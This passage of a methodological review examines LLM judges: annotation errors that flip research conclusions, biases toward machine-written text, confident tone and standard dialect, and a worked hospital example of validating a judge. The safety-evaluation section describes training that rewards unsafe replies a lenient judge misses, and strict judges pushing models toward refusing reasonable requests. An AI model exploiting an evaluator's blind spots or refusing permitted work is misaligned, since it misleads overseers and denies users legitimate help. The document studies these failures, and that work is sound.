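Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such errors change a conclusion. They took 37 annotation tasks from 21 published social science studies and had 18 models produce 13 million labels, using at least five prompts for each task. They tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, once with human labels and once with each set of model labels. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one based on human labels.

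| Source of labels | Found a difference where human labels showed none | Missed a difference | Reversed a difference | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall risk is the average of two error rates, one for hypotheses where human labels showed no difference and one for those where they did. This risk ranged from 31% for the best models to 50% for the smallest, which is hardly better than random labels. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion about a difference, the estimated size of that difference was within 10% of the correct size in only 2.7% of cases.

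The risk of a wrong conclusion also varied between tasks, from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models on tasks such as classifying political ideology. High accuracy did not remove the risk, and on one task some labels led to wrong conclusions half of the time even though their F1 score was 93%. The risk was no lower on tasks where human annotators agreed more with each other.

Because the result can depend on the model and prompt, a researcher could try several combinations and report the one that gives the desired answer. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where human labels showed no difference, at least one combination produced a false one. Where human labels did show a difference, at least one combination hid it for 98.1% of the hypotheses, and at least one reversed it for 68.3%. These figures are less surprising given that each task had at least 90 combinations. But even among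 the seven best models, a false difference was possible for 69.7% of the hypotheses where human labels showed none.

Honest researchers who try only one combination face the same problem, because they cannot tell whether another would have given a different answer. The general type of prompt, such as whether it was detailed or brief or included examples, did little to predict errors, accounting for less than 1% of the variation that Baumann and colleagues could explain. How close a result was to the threshold for significance predicted errors much better, with error rates approaching 70% near p = 0.05.

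The models do not cause all of these errors, since a result just short of significance could also change if different people labelled the texts. However, Baumann and colleagues report that their estimates stayed largely stable when they allowed for uncertainty in the human results. Current models may make fewer errors, because the newest models in the study are from the generation of GPT-4o and Qwen3, and the researchers limited answers to 20 tokens, which left no room for reasoning. But even an accurate model can produce a false finding like the one about complaints, which required only that the errors differed between the groups.

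Few researchers seem to check for this. Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers on annotation with language models. Of the 85 that recommended the practice, 48 did not address validation. Human labels offer some protection. An analysis that used only 100 human labels found false differences about 10% of the time, though such a small sample misses many real ones. A later section covers methods that combine human and model labels.

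### Safety evaluations with a lenient judge

In a typical safety evaluation, researchers send a model risky requests and have a judge label each reply as safe or unsafe. A lenient judge makes the model look safer than it is. Suppose 50 of 1,000 replies are unsafe, and the judge catches 60% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the safe ones. It labels about 35 replies unsafe, so the published rate is 3.5% when the true rate is 5%.

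A perfect result can also be misleading if the judge misses unsafe replies. If a judge flags none of 300 replies, the usual 95% upper limit on the rate of flagged replies is about 1%. The limit on the true rate of unsafe replies is about 1.7% if the judge catches 60% of them, and about 5% if it catches 20%.

Surface features of a reply can also mislead safety judges. This matters most when developers compare a model before and after safety training, because the training may change the style of the replies as well as their content. Suppose 5% of the replies are unsafe both before and after training, but the judge catches 80% of them before and, because of the new style, only 50% after. If the judge raises no false alarms, the reported rate of unsafe replies falls from 4% to 2.5%, although the model is no safer.

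The risk is greater if the same judge guided the training. Chehbouni and colleagues give the example of safety alignment, where judges help to improve a model as well as evaluate it. Training then rewards any reply that the judge accepts, including unsafe replies that it wrongly classifies as safe. The evaluation repeats these errors, so it is likely to miss the unsafe replies that remain.

An overly strict judge labels harmless replies as unsafe, which can make a safe model look dangerous and lead developers to train it to refuse reasonable requests. These false alarms can also offset missed unsafe replies in the total. If a judge misses 20 unsafe replies and wrongly flags 20 safe ones, the measured rate of unsafe replies is still correct, but a developer who fixes only the flagged replies would leave all 20 missed ones in place.

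## Effects on people, and who is responsible for checking

When a judge grades a person's writing, such as a student's essay or a job application, an error can lower that person's grade or lose them an interview. Many judges rate machine-like wording higher than people do, which most obviously harms people who write without a language model.

### Résumés written by people and by models

The most detailed evidence of this harm comes from hiring. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) used 2,245 résumés that job seekers wrote before language models were in wide use. Nine models each wrote a new opening summary for every résumé, based on the rest of its contents. Each model then compared its own summary with the applicant's and picked the stronger one.

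The larger models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, were 67 to 82 percentage points more likely to choose their own summary than the applicant's after the researchers controlled for length, tone and other measurable features of the text. GPT-4o, with a gap of 82 points, would choose its own summary in 91% of otherwise comparable pairs.

A model that favoured any machine-written summary would produce the same result, so this comparison cannot isolate self-preference. When three of the models compared their summaries with each other's, the results were weaker and mixed. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own by 12 and 15.5 points, Llama had little preference, and GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own. The 67% to 82% therefore probably reflects mostly a general preference for machine-written text.

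Some of the models' preference for their own summaries may be deserved, since Xu and colleagues cite a study in which software that helped applicants write their résumés increased hiring. However, they report that the models chose their own summaries even where human annotators preferred the applicant's. That comparison used only three annotators and 30 pairs of summaries for each pairing of sources.

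To estimate the effect on applicants, the researchers simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Five candidates entered each pool twice, once with their own summary and once with the evaluating model's, and the model chose four of the ten résumés. Résumés with the model's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation, with the largest gaps in business fields such as sales and accounting. If the 60% is a relative increase, these résumés took about 2.5 of the four places, compared with 2 in an even split. If it is a difference between probabilities, like the study's other figures, they took more. The simulation did not include summaries written by other models, so it does not show whether applicants who used the evaluating model would have an advantage over those who used a different chatbot.

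These figures are not error rates for judges in research, because the models had only a general instruction to choose the stronger of two descriptions of the same person, while judges in research usually grade different texts against stated criteria. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. The study does show how this preference can affect people when a judge's verdict decides an outcome, as it also does when researchers use judges to rank student essays or grant applications.

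Xu and colleagues reduced the preference in two ways. Telling the judge to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the text lowered it from 79% to 30% for Llama 3.3 70B, but only from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o. Combining GPT-4o with two very small models in a majority vote lowered it to 30%, though much of this reduction may come from added noise. If the two small models voted at random, the preference would still halve, from 82% to 41%, but so would GPT-4o's advantage over guessing when one résumé really is better.

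### Phrasing, dialect and identity

A judge may also mark people down for the kind of English they write. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 504 papers submitted to the ICLR conference. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper in four ways, with instructions to keep the scientific content the same. One version used phrasing typical of native English writers, one used phrasing typical of non-native writers, one had a confident tone and one had a cautious tone. Six models reviewed each version separately and scored it from 1 to 10. The table shows how often each version scored higher, and how often a model would have accepted a paper in only one of the two tones.

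| Reviewer | Native / non-native version scored higher | Confident / cautious version scored higher | Accepted only if confident / only if cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17% / 14% | 20% / 8% | 5.6% / 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% / 21% | 40% / 6% | 21.0% / 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33% / 32% | 36% / 27% | 15.1% / 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 24% / 19% | 52% / 9% | 0.2% / 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 19% / 17% | 36% / 10% | 0.2% / 0.0% |
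| GLM-4.7 | 37% / 34% | 55% / 19% | 19.6% / 7.9% |

No model had a statistically significant preference for native or non-native phrasing. The difference was detectable, because three of the models strongly favoured the native version when the prompt told them to give weight to style. But both versions were correct, publishable English, so the result does not apply to writing with mistakes.

Tone mattered much more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the most lopsided preference for confident papers, even though its scores on the original papers matched human reviewers' scores more closely than those reviewers matched each other. But the cautious versions had 13.6 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals, and a reviewer could reasonably take that many as a sign of weaker evidence. All six models scored the cautious versions below the originals, while only two scored the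 confident versions significantly above them, so the main risk is to authors who hedge heavily. This could still affect non-native writers, because earlier research the paper cites found they express doubt and certainty differently from native writers.

Language models penalize non-native phrasing more clearly when they grade student essays. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested two models on 180 student responses with controlled changes in style. One model scored essays with non-native phrasing 1.35 points lower and the other scored them 0.90 points lower, even though the prompt warned against such bias. Style made little difference in mathematics and programming, where the judge can compare an answer with a correct solution.

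Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, tested three models for dialect bias using 2,019 tweets in African American English. Crowd workers had rewritten each tweet in Standard American English, keeping its meaning. The models rated every version from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence, politeness and articulation. The Standard versions scored higher on positive traits and lower on negative ones, mostly by small to moderate amounts.

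The gap generally widened when a model rated both versions side by side. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size (the mean difference divided by its standard deviation) rose by 52%. This is a concern for pairwise judging, although the models were rating traits rather than answer quality, and the crowd workers may have changed more than the dialect. Researchers who compare texts by speakers of different dialects should therefore test both pairwise and pointwise judging.

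Judges may be biased partly because some kinds of text are more familiar to them. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), all six models tested preferred a continuation in Standard American English even when the text before it was in African American English. If judges favour predictable text, people who write in this dialect would lose points. But predictability does not seem to fully explain such biases. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found that judges favoured answers in major languages over answers in other languages, and that this preference correlated only slightly with predictability.

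Marioriyad and colleagues tested whether an author's identity affects verdicts by adding labels that described the author. Labels for age and education shifted verdicts, and the judges' written reasons almost never mentioned the author's age. Gender labels had no real effect, and ethnicity labels had no consistent effect. This does not rule out racial bias, because the result can depend on how a test signals race. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found little average difference in how models treated Black and white users when only names signalled race, but often found a difference when dialect or explicit labels did. A test that only swaps names could therefore miss an effect of dialect.

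### Questions on which people disagree

People often disagree about whether a post is hate speech, and the disagreement can be informative. A slur may be an insult to one reader and a reclaimed word to another. Studies reviewed in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) found that annotators' identity and experience shape their labels, and that amateurs label more text as hate speech than experts do. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) notes that low agreement is common even with detailed guidelines.

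Suppose six of ten raters call a post hateful and four do not. A judge that gives one verdict labels the post as hate speech, and the study does not record the other view. If the four belong to the group that the post is about, the study has lost the opinions it most needed. Running the judge ten times would not recover them, because the variation between runs reflects randomness in one model rather than disagreement between people.

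A majority vote among human raters also hides minority views, as *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) argues about the boundary between hateful and merely offensive posts. But researchers who collected each rater's labels separately can return to them later, which isn't possible in a study that used only one model. Chehbouni and colleagues add that models tend to agree with each other more than human annotators do, which can make a disputed question look settled.

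High agreement with people does not remove the problem. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), GPT-5-mini's labels matched the human label on 86.4% of 7,838 texts. In 748 of the 1,066 mismatches, the model labelled the text as hate speech and people had not. Comparing the model with one final human label per text cannot show how many of these are clear errors and how many are texts people would disagree about. The section on validation covers how to keep such disagreement in the data.

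### Annotators, confidential text and energy

Judges also replace paid work. Chehbouni and colleagues point out that annotation is the main income of many crowd workers, who face very low wages and little protection. They don't estimate how much of this work judges have replaced. They accept that some of the work is harmful, because content moderators regularly see traumatic material, including child sexual abuse, but they argue for better working conditions instead of simply removing the jobs. For traumatic material, one compromise is to have a judge label most of the texts and pay trained people to check a sample. NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* (2026), which sets the rules of a leading machine-learning conference, requires authors to pay crowd workers at least the local minimum hourly wage, but this doesn't help workers whom a judge has replaced.

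Confidentiality is a more immediate problem for many researchers. Using a leading model as a judge usually means sending every text to its provider, including any patient messages or interview transcripts. Conferences already restrict this for unpublished papers. NeurIPS forbids reviewers from sharing submissions with language models it has not approved. ICML's *2026 Policy for LLM use in reviewing* (2026) lets some reviewers use models, but only tools that do not train on the text and that limit how long they store it. These rules are not evidence of how often leaks happen, but the two ICML conditions are a sensible minimum for confidential research data. Running a downloaded model on the institution's own computers avoids sending the text to a provider.

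The evidence on energy is the weakest of the three. Chehbouni and colleagues cite research on language models' electricity use, water use and carbon emissions, but give no figure for judging. They note that researchers tend to choose large models or panels of several models, which use more energy. Other remedies for unreliable verdicts also increase energy use. Three judges that each read a pair in both orders five times make 30 calls instead of one. In a study of a few hundred texts, the extra energy probably matters less than a wrong conclusion would, but it could matter when a judge scores millions of outputs during training.

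### Who should check a judge

The people who publish a judge can document its model version, prompt and known biases, and warn against uses they have not tested. *ReproEvalCard* (Pattnayak and Bhatia, 2026) proposes a short reporting standard for evaluations that includes prompts and judge settings. But a publisher cannot know whether a later user will grade poems or medical advice, in which language, by what criteria, or what a bad score will lead to. Good agreement on one task often does not carry over to another, so the main duty to check a judge falls on the user, who knows these details.

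Conferences and their reviewers usually cannot check a language-model judge themselves, but they can refuse to accept results from an unchecked one. Their current rules rarely require such a check. Under the NeurIPS handbook, authors should describe the use of a language model in implementing their method if it is an important, original or non-standard part of the approach. This may not cover a judge that only grades the method's output. An author could also call the judge standard, since nearly half of recent text-generation papers use one. However, the handbook makes authors responsible for everything in the paper, which would include a judge's mistakes.

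NeurIPS asks for more in its track for papers about evaluation. It expects authors to explain which claims their contribution supports, under what assumptions and with what limitations (*2026 Evaluations & Datasets Track Call for Papers*, 2026). It also asks reviewers to assess the rigour and validity of new evaluation methods (*Evaluations & Datasets 2026 Reviewing Guidelines*, 2026). A reviewer could use these rules to request human labels, but neither document contains a specific check for LLM judges. The rules also do not cover main-track papers that only use a judge to report results.

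ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system of several major language technology conferences, has authors fill in a checklist. The checklist covers the model and settings of any existing evaluation software and whether results come from one run or several, but not whether a model used as a judge agrees with people. Authors who use human annotators must answer five more questions, on instructions, recruitment and pay, consent, ethics approval and the annotators' backgrounds, so those who replace annotators with a model have less to explain.

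Adding a question about judge validation to the Responsible NLP Checklist would be easy. The answers would be public, because accepted papers have included the completed checklist as an appendix since 2025 (ACL Rolling Review, *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*, 2025). Misleading answers can lead to rejection without review.

Conferences are much stricter about using language models to judge submitted papers than about using them to judge the results in those papers. The NeurIPS evaluation track bans reviewers from using language models, and even ICML's more permissive policy forbids asking a model for a paper's strengths and weaknesses. The NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review rules set no comparable limit on authors who use a model to judge their results.

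Requiring human labels would help only if authors also described how they collected them. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) examined human evaluations in language-technology papers from 2023 to 2025. It covered 284 papers read in full and over 1,800 more analysed with a model's help. Many left out details that readers needed to tell who had given the ratings or what the ratings measured.

The main objection to mandatory validation is that it would burden poorly funded groups most. If two people each label 200 answers at three minutes per answer, the work takes 20 hours. That costs $400 at $20 an hour, or $3,000 with medical specialists at $150 an hour. For a language with few speakers, qualified raters may be hard to find at any price. A strict rule could therefore exclude researchers who study languages and communities that large companies neglect.

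But judges are often least dependable in these settings, so a general exemption would leave the same communities with the least trustworthy results. A fairer rule would require less evidence for modest claims and more when a paper's conclusion depends on the judge or could affect people. Conferences and funders could also pay for shared sets of human labels in neglected languages. ACL Rolling Review already accepts a justified "no" as an answer, so a group that could not afford validation could say so and limit its claims.

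## How to validate a judge in one's own setting

A small team can usually find out in a few weeks whether a judge is good enough for its study. In the invented example used here, a hospital research group uses language models to summarise the leaflets that come with medicines. The group wants to compare summaries from its new system with those from its old system and from the hospital's medical writers. There are thousands of summaries, so it hopes to have an LLM judge grade most of them.

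### Define the quality, the decision and the pass mark

The group decides to count a summary as acceptable if it contradicts nothing in the leaflet and omits no warning that would change what a patient does. This standard is narrower than "good summary", which is too vague because one rater may reward readability and another completeness.

The group also writes down the decision that depends on the result. The hospital will switch systems if the new system's share of acceptable summaries is at least 5 percentage points higher than the old system's. For this comparison, a judge equally strict with both systems is useful even if somewhat too strict. If the hospital wanted the judge to approve each summary before patients saw it, specificity (the share of bad summaries that the judge rejects) would matter most.

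The group sets its pass marks before it sees any verdicts, because it is easy to decide afterwards that a mediocre result is good enough. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for specificity, the range of values that fit the data, must be at least 0.70. The gap between any two sources in the judge's verdicts must also be within 4 points of the gap in the human labels. A larger error could account for most of the 5-point improvement the hospital wants.

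### Sample the texts that the judge will grade

The group picks 180 leaflets at random and collects three summaries of each, one from the old system, one from the new system and one from the medical writers, for a total of 540. The human-written summaries are essential because many judges prefer machine-written text. The systems should also be current. Dietz and colleagues warn that a judge tested only on older systems may not recognise the best new ones. They also advise against using public test sets that the judge may have seen in training.

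A random sample may contain few or no serious failures, so the group also makes a set by planting errors in good summaries, such as changing "twice daily" to "twice weekly". It reports results on this set separately because planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, uses a similar set to check the judges that monitor its products. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) reports that only 0.6% of the judges' flags were initially real failures. The company then softened its rubrics, chose a suitable model for each of its 21 judges, and counted a failure only if repeated runs all agreed. The share of correct flags rose to 49%, and all 21 judges still caught every failure in a set of egregious cases.

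That set shows that the judges still catch the worst failures, but not whether they catch subtle ones. If a judge catches a subtle failure in 80% of runs, a rule that requires three independent runs to agree catches it only 51% of the time (0.8³). A test set should therefore also include moderate failures.

If a group uses the judge's verdicts to choose which summaries people label, it has to weight the labeled summaries to avoid distorting the result. Suppose 400 of 2,000 summaries are bad, and the judge rejects 320 of them along with 80 good ones. People label all 400 rejected summaries and a random 400 of the 1,600 accepted ones. They find 320 bad summaries among the rejected ones and about 20 among the accepted ones, which suggests a specificity (the share of bad summaries the judge rejects) of 0.94. The true figure is 0.80, because each accepted summary in the sample stands for four,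 so the 20 bad ones represent about 80.

### Include enough bad answers

Adding bad answers to the test makes a specificity estimate more precise, but adding good ones does not. The table shows what a team can conclude when a judge rejects 80% of the bad summaries.

| Bad summaries in the test | Rejected by the judge | 95% interval for specificity | Random summaries needed if 20% are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
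| 20 | 16 | 0.58 to 0.92 | 100 |
| 50 | 40 | 0.67 to 0.89 | 250 |
| 90 | 72 | 0.71 to 0.87 | 450 |
| 200 | 160 | 0.74 to 0.85 | 1,000 |

If the judge rejects 16 of 20 bad summaries in the test, the 95% confidence interval for the share it would miss in normal use runs from 8% to 42%. With 200 bad summaries and the same 80% rejection rate, the interval is about a third as wide. At that rate, the hospital group needs around 90 bad summaries for the lower end of the interval for the judge's rejection rate to reach the pass mark of 0.70.

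Comparing the judge's error rates on two systems takes even more data. If the judge rejects 16 of 20 bad summaries from one system and 12 of 20 from another, the 20-point difference could easily be due to chance. If it rejects 80 of 100 and 60 of 100, chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

### Label without seeing the judge's verdicts

Three pharmacists who wrote none of the summaries label all 540. They see the leaflet and the summary, but not the summary's source or the judge's verdict. At three minutes per summary, this takes each of them 27 hours. The majority verdict is used as the human label, and the group also keeps the individual labels.

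Showing annotators the judge's verdicts would save time but make their labels less independent. Dietz and colleagues cite experiments in which people who saw a model's answer first tended to adopt it, even when it was clearly wrong. If a team does have people check a judge's labels, Dietz and colleagues suggest planting wrong labels among them. An annotator who misses most of the planted errors is probably approving labels without reading carefully.

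Before testing the judge, the group measures how well the pharmacists agree. It starts with the development set, 90 summaries of 30 leaflets. Suppose Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement among several raters, is only 0.45. The pharmacists discuss the disputed summaries and find that one of them rejects a summary that omits any side effect, while the others allow it to omit very rare ones. They add a rule about rare side effects and label the set again.

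Changes like this are normal, and *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) calls them criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they partly work out those criteria by grading. The first 50 labels may therefore follow a different standard from the last 50, and a judge that applied the final standard perfectly would seem to make mistakes on the early items. The group can avoid this by settling the criteria on the development set, relabelling that set, and only then labelling the remaining 450 summaries.

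University of Notre Dame's *Can We Trust AI to Judge?* describes a tool that lets users break their judging criteria into small testable statements and adjust them during the evaluation. One of its developers says an advantage of the tool is that it needs no correct labels. The tool can help a team write a better prompt, but the team still needs human labels to check whether the judge follows that prompt.

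### Tune the prompt on one part of the data and test it on the rest

The group uses the 90 development summaries to choose a model and a prompt, then runs the final judge once on the 450 test summaries. It keeps all three summaries of a leaflet in the same set, because otherwise it could tune the prompt to the details of a leaflet that also appears in the test set.

A model's general ranking is a poor guide to which judges to try. AICET found that a high Elo rating did not predict how well a model rejected bad answers. The development set is too small to distinguish between judges or prompts with similar results. If it contains 18 bad summaries, a prompt that catches 15 of them is not clearly better than one that catches 13.

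The judge's prompt should contain the same criteria during validation as in the study. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues found in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* that judges were nearly always more lenient about a rule when it was part of a longer list. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked a reply about giving melatonin to a 10-year-old against only a rule on regulated advice. It found none when it checked the same reply against a full set of rules. In all the models tested, the inconsistency grew with the number of rules. It is therefore safer to use separate prompts for separate criteria, such as contradictions and missing warnings.

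If the judge also gives an overall verdict, the group can check whether it follows from the judge's verdicts on the two conditions. A judge that reports a missing warning but still accepts the summary is not applying the hospital's definition. The group can avoid this problem by computing the overall verdict from the two separate ones. For scored rubrics, *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related check, which estimates how much of the overall verdict the explicit criteria explain.

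A judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, for example by rejecting a summary that gives a wrong dose only because the summary seems too short. FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026), a Japanese summary of a Netflix blog post, describes how Netflix checks for this in a judge that grades short explanations of why the service recommends a film or series. A second model compares the judge's reasons for rejecting an explanation with reasons written by human raters. In a small study, people can compare the reasons themselves for a few dozen rejected texts.

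### Report the errors for each source

Suppose the hospital group gets these results on its 450 test summaries:

| Source | Acceptable, according to pharmacists | Acceptable, according to judge | Kappa | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 74% | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| New system | 80% | 84% | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Medical writers | 87% | 76% | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
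| All 450 | 80% | 78% | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.80 |

In the bottom row, the judge agrees with the pharmacists on 90% of the summaries, and the lower end of the interval for specificity is 0.71, just above the pass mark. However, the judge ranks the new system above the medical writers, while the pharmacists rank the writers first. It rejects 19 of the writers' 130 acceptable summaries but only 8 of the two systems' 230.

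The judge therefore fails the second pass mark for any comparison with the writers, and the group has to use human labels for those comparisons. The gap between the two systems is 10 points by the judge's scores and 6.7 by the pharmacists' labels. The 3.3-point difference is within the limit of 4, but its margin of error is about 6 points either way. The group needs more labels, or a statistical correction of the judge's scores, before it can rely on the size of the improvement.

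A judge can also rank systems correctly while making many mistakes on individual texts, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel. Dietz and colleagues cite research on dialogue systems in which the ranking of systems matched the human ranking perfectly, although agreement on individual labels ranged from 0.12 to 0.61. Such a judge might be good enough to rank those systems but not to decide which summaries patients see. A team should therefore report both the agreement on individual labels and the result for each system.

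### Change the texts and run the judge again

The group next takes 50 acceptable summaries and makes two kinds of edit. Harmless edits, such as adding bullet points or rewording a sentence, should leave the verdict unchanged. Harmful edits, such as deleting a warning about alcohol, should change the verdict to a rejection. Both kinds are necessary because a judge that accepts everything would pass a test made only of harmless edits. A pharmacist checks every edit before it goes to the judge.

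The group also runs the judge several times on the unedited summaries. If 4% of verdicts change between identical runs and 10% change after adding bullet points, the formatting probably accounts for only about 6 of those 10 percentage points. A team that uses pairwise judging should also present every pair in both orders.

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes free software from the research institute RAND that automates much of this. A language model writes the edited versions, a person can accept, correct or reject them, and the software reports how often the judge gives the expected verdict. Dev and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judges of student essays (Persuade) and two sets of safety-related answers (HarmBench and FORTRESS). The table shows the average share of expected verdicts across the four judges.

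| Test | Persuade | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged text, repeated runs | 38% | 68% | 83% |
| Changed spacing or indentation (three tests) | 35% to 53% | 50% to 62% | 73% to 83% |
| Paraphrase | 60% | 72% | 58% |
| Longer version | 43% | 77% | 65% |
| Answer rewritten to reverse the correct verdict | not tested | 63% | 50% |

To isolate the effect of an edit, a team should compare the judge's verdict on the edited text with its verdict on the original. Dev and colleagues conclude that no judge was reliable on every benchmark, which is well supported. They also conclude that formatting changes usually did more harm than changes in wording, which is doubtful. On Persuade, where the judge had to give the exact score from 1 to 6, the judges seem to have missed the expected score about as often on unchanged essays as on reformatted ones, so the formatting may have had little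 effect. On FORTRESS, paraphrasing lowered the results much more than formatting did. Each of these benchmarks used only ten source texts.

The harness also tested records of AI agents carrying out tasks, with Claude Opus 4.5 in place of Sonnet. Opus accepted 15 of 16 records edited to satisfy the rules but caught only 11 of 16 edited to break them. Gemini accepted 12 and caught 14. Both judges were right in 26 of 32 cases, but Opus erred mostly by accepting records that broke the rules, and Gemini mostly by rejecting records that satisfied them. Human review was essential here because reviewers had to correct 14 of the 16 records the software edited to break the rules.

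Google published guidance on LLM judges in October 2026. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) lists the three parts of this guidance: measuring how much scores vary between repeated runs, comparing the judge with human experts using measures that correct for chance agreement, and using several judges. Google recommends a separate judge for each criterion and at least two different models to judge the same text.

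The advice to use separate judges fits the findings of Liao and colleagues. But Google also suggests that consensus between models can help teams spot problems without immediate human review. Relying on that consensus is riskier because models can share errors. Podkopaev (2026) argues in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* for giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated.

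RAND's protocol uses edits to find what changes a verdict, and Google's uses a comparison with experts to measure how often verdicts are right. A team that used both could still miss the hospital judge's bias against the medical writers unless it also calculated error rates separately for each source.

### Compare the judge with a human rater

A kappa of 0.70 does not in itself show whether the judge is good enough, because people also disagree with one another. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test of whether a judge can replace a human rater. It requires at least three people who have labelled the same 50 to 100 items, and works as follows:

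1. Leave out one person, for example a pharmacist called Ana.
2. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining people who agree with the judge and the share who agree with Ana. The higher share wins the item, and a tie counts as a win for both.
3. Calculate the share of items that the judge wins and the share that Ana wins.
4. Use a t-test to check whether the judge's share is significantly higher than Ana's share minus a margin, called ε (epsilon). The margin allows for the lower cost of a judge. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
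5. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

Suppose Ana and the judge give the same verdict on 84 of 100 summaries. On the other 16, the two remaining pharmacists side with Ana nine times, side with the judge five times and split twice. Ana wins 95 items (84 + 9 + 2) and the judge wins 91 (84 + 5 + 2). With a margin of 0.2, the judge passes easily (t ≈ −4.3). With a margin of 0.1, it narrowly fails (t ≈ −1.6, when about −1.66 is needed). The result depends on the margin, and the recommended margin is largest when the human raters are experts. The high cost of expert labels is a reason to want a judge, but it does not make errors in medical summaries less harmful, so the hospital group should choose the smaller margin.

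The basic test can also pass a useless judge when most items are good. Suppose Ana rejects 10 of 100 summaries, and the other two pharmacists both reject eight of those and accept two. A judge that accepts everything wins 92 items and Ana wins 98. With a margin of 0.2, the judge passes against her (t ≈ −4.5). Calderon and colleagues offer a variant for imbalanced labels. Reporting specificity also helps, because a value of 0 would show that this judge never rejects a bad summary.

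Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. No model passed on the tenth, MT-Bench, which is the dataset behind the claim that judges agree with people as well as people agree with each other. On the SummEval news summaries, most models passed for coherence and relevance but failed for consistency and fluency. Most models did better when shown four labelled examples, but asking for step-by-step reasoning often made the results worse.

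*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test for projects in which different people label different items. It draws three human labels per item and measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, then replaces one of the three labels with the judge's and measures agreement again. It repeats this on many random resamples of the items. The judge passes if it is statistically clear that the replacement increases disagreement by less than 10%. If the pharmacists' alpha is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so alpha must fall by less than 0.04.

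In simulations where the true labels were known, a judge more accurate than the human raters passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200. Less accurate judges passed less than 5% of the time. Omar and colleagues then tested 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. Choosing the best prompt for each combination raised this to 95, though some of the increase may be luck, because the prompts were chosen and tested on the same items.

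Whether a judge passed the test depended more on the task than on the model. Every judge passed for restaurant reviews, but none passed for a dataset about loneliness, where people agreed almost perfectly (alpha 0.90). With the best judge, alpha fell to 0.61. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only if human agreement is at least 0.2, because random verdicts can pass when agreement is below 0.1.

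A judge that passes either test is about as good as a typical member of that group of raters. If the raters are careless, the standard is low, so Calderon and colleagues recommend publishing the raters' qualifications and how much they agree with each other. Neither test can detect an error that the judge shares with the raters. A judge that passes a test on all the data may still treat one source unfairly, so the hospital group should run the test separately for each source if it has enough labels.

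### Allow for more than one defensible rating

Careful raters may still disagree in some cases, even when the criteria are clear. For example, a leaflet may recommend taking a tablet with food, while a summary of it recommends food only for people with a sensitive stomach. One pharmacist may call this a contradiction and another a harmless simplification. If each has to give a single verdict, the ratings won't show that both may consider either answer defensible.

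Sometimes more than one rating of a text is reasonable, which Guerdan and colleagues (2025) call rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. They propose that raters mark every rating they consider reasonable instead of choosing one. They found that when raters are forced to choose one, validating judges against their ratings can lead researchers to select a worse judge.

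Suppose that 80 of 100 summaries have a clear verdict and 20 could reasonably go either way. Judge A is right on all 80 clear cases and rejects all 20 ambiguous ones. The pharmacists, forced to choose, accept 14 of those 20, so judge A agrees with them on 86 summaries. Judge B makes 8 mistakes on the clear cases but matches the pharmacists on 18 of the ambiguous ones, for a total of 90. Judge B looks better, even though only judge B made real mistakes. If the pharmacists had marked both verdicts as reasonable for the ambiguous summaries, judge A would have scored 100 and judge B 92.

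Judge A's strictness could still affect the comparison if one system produces more ambiguous summaries than another, because rejecting all of them lowers that system's score. The group should therefore report the ambiguous cases separately and check whether they change the result.

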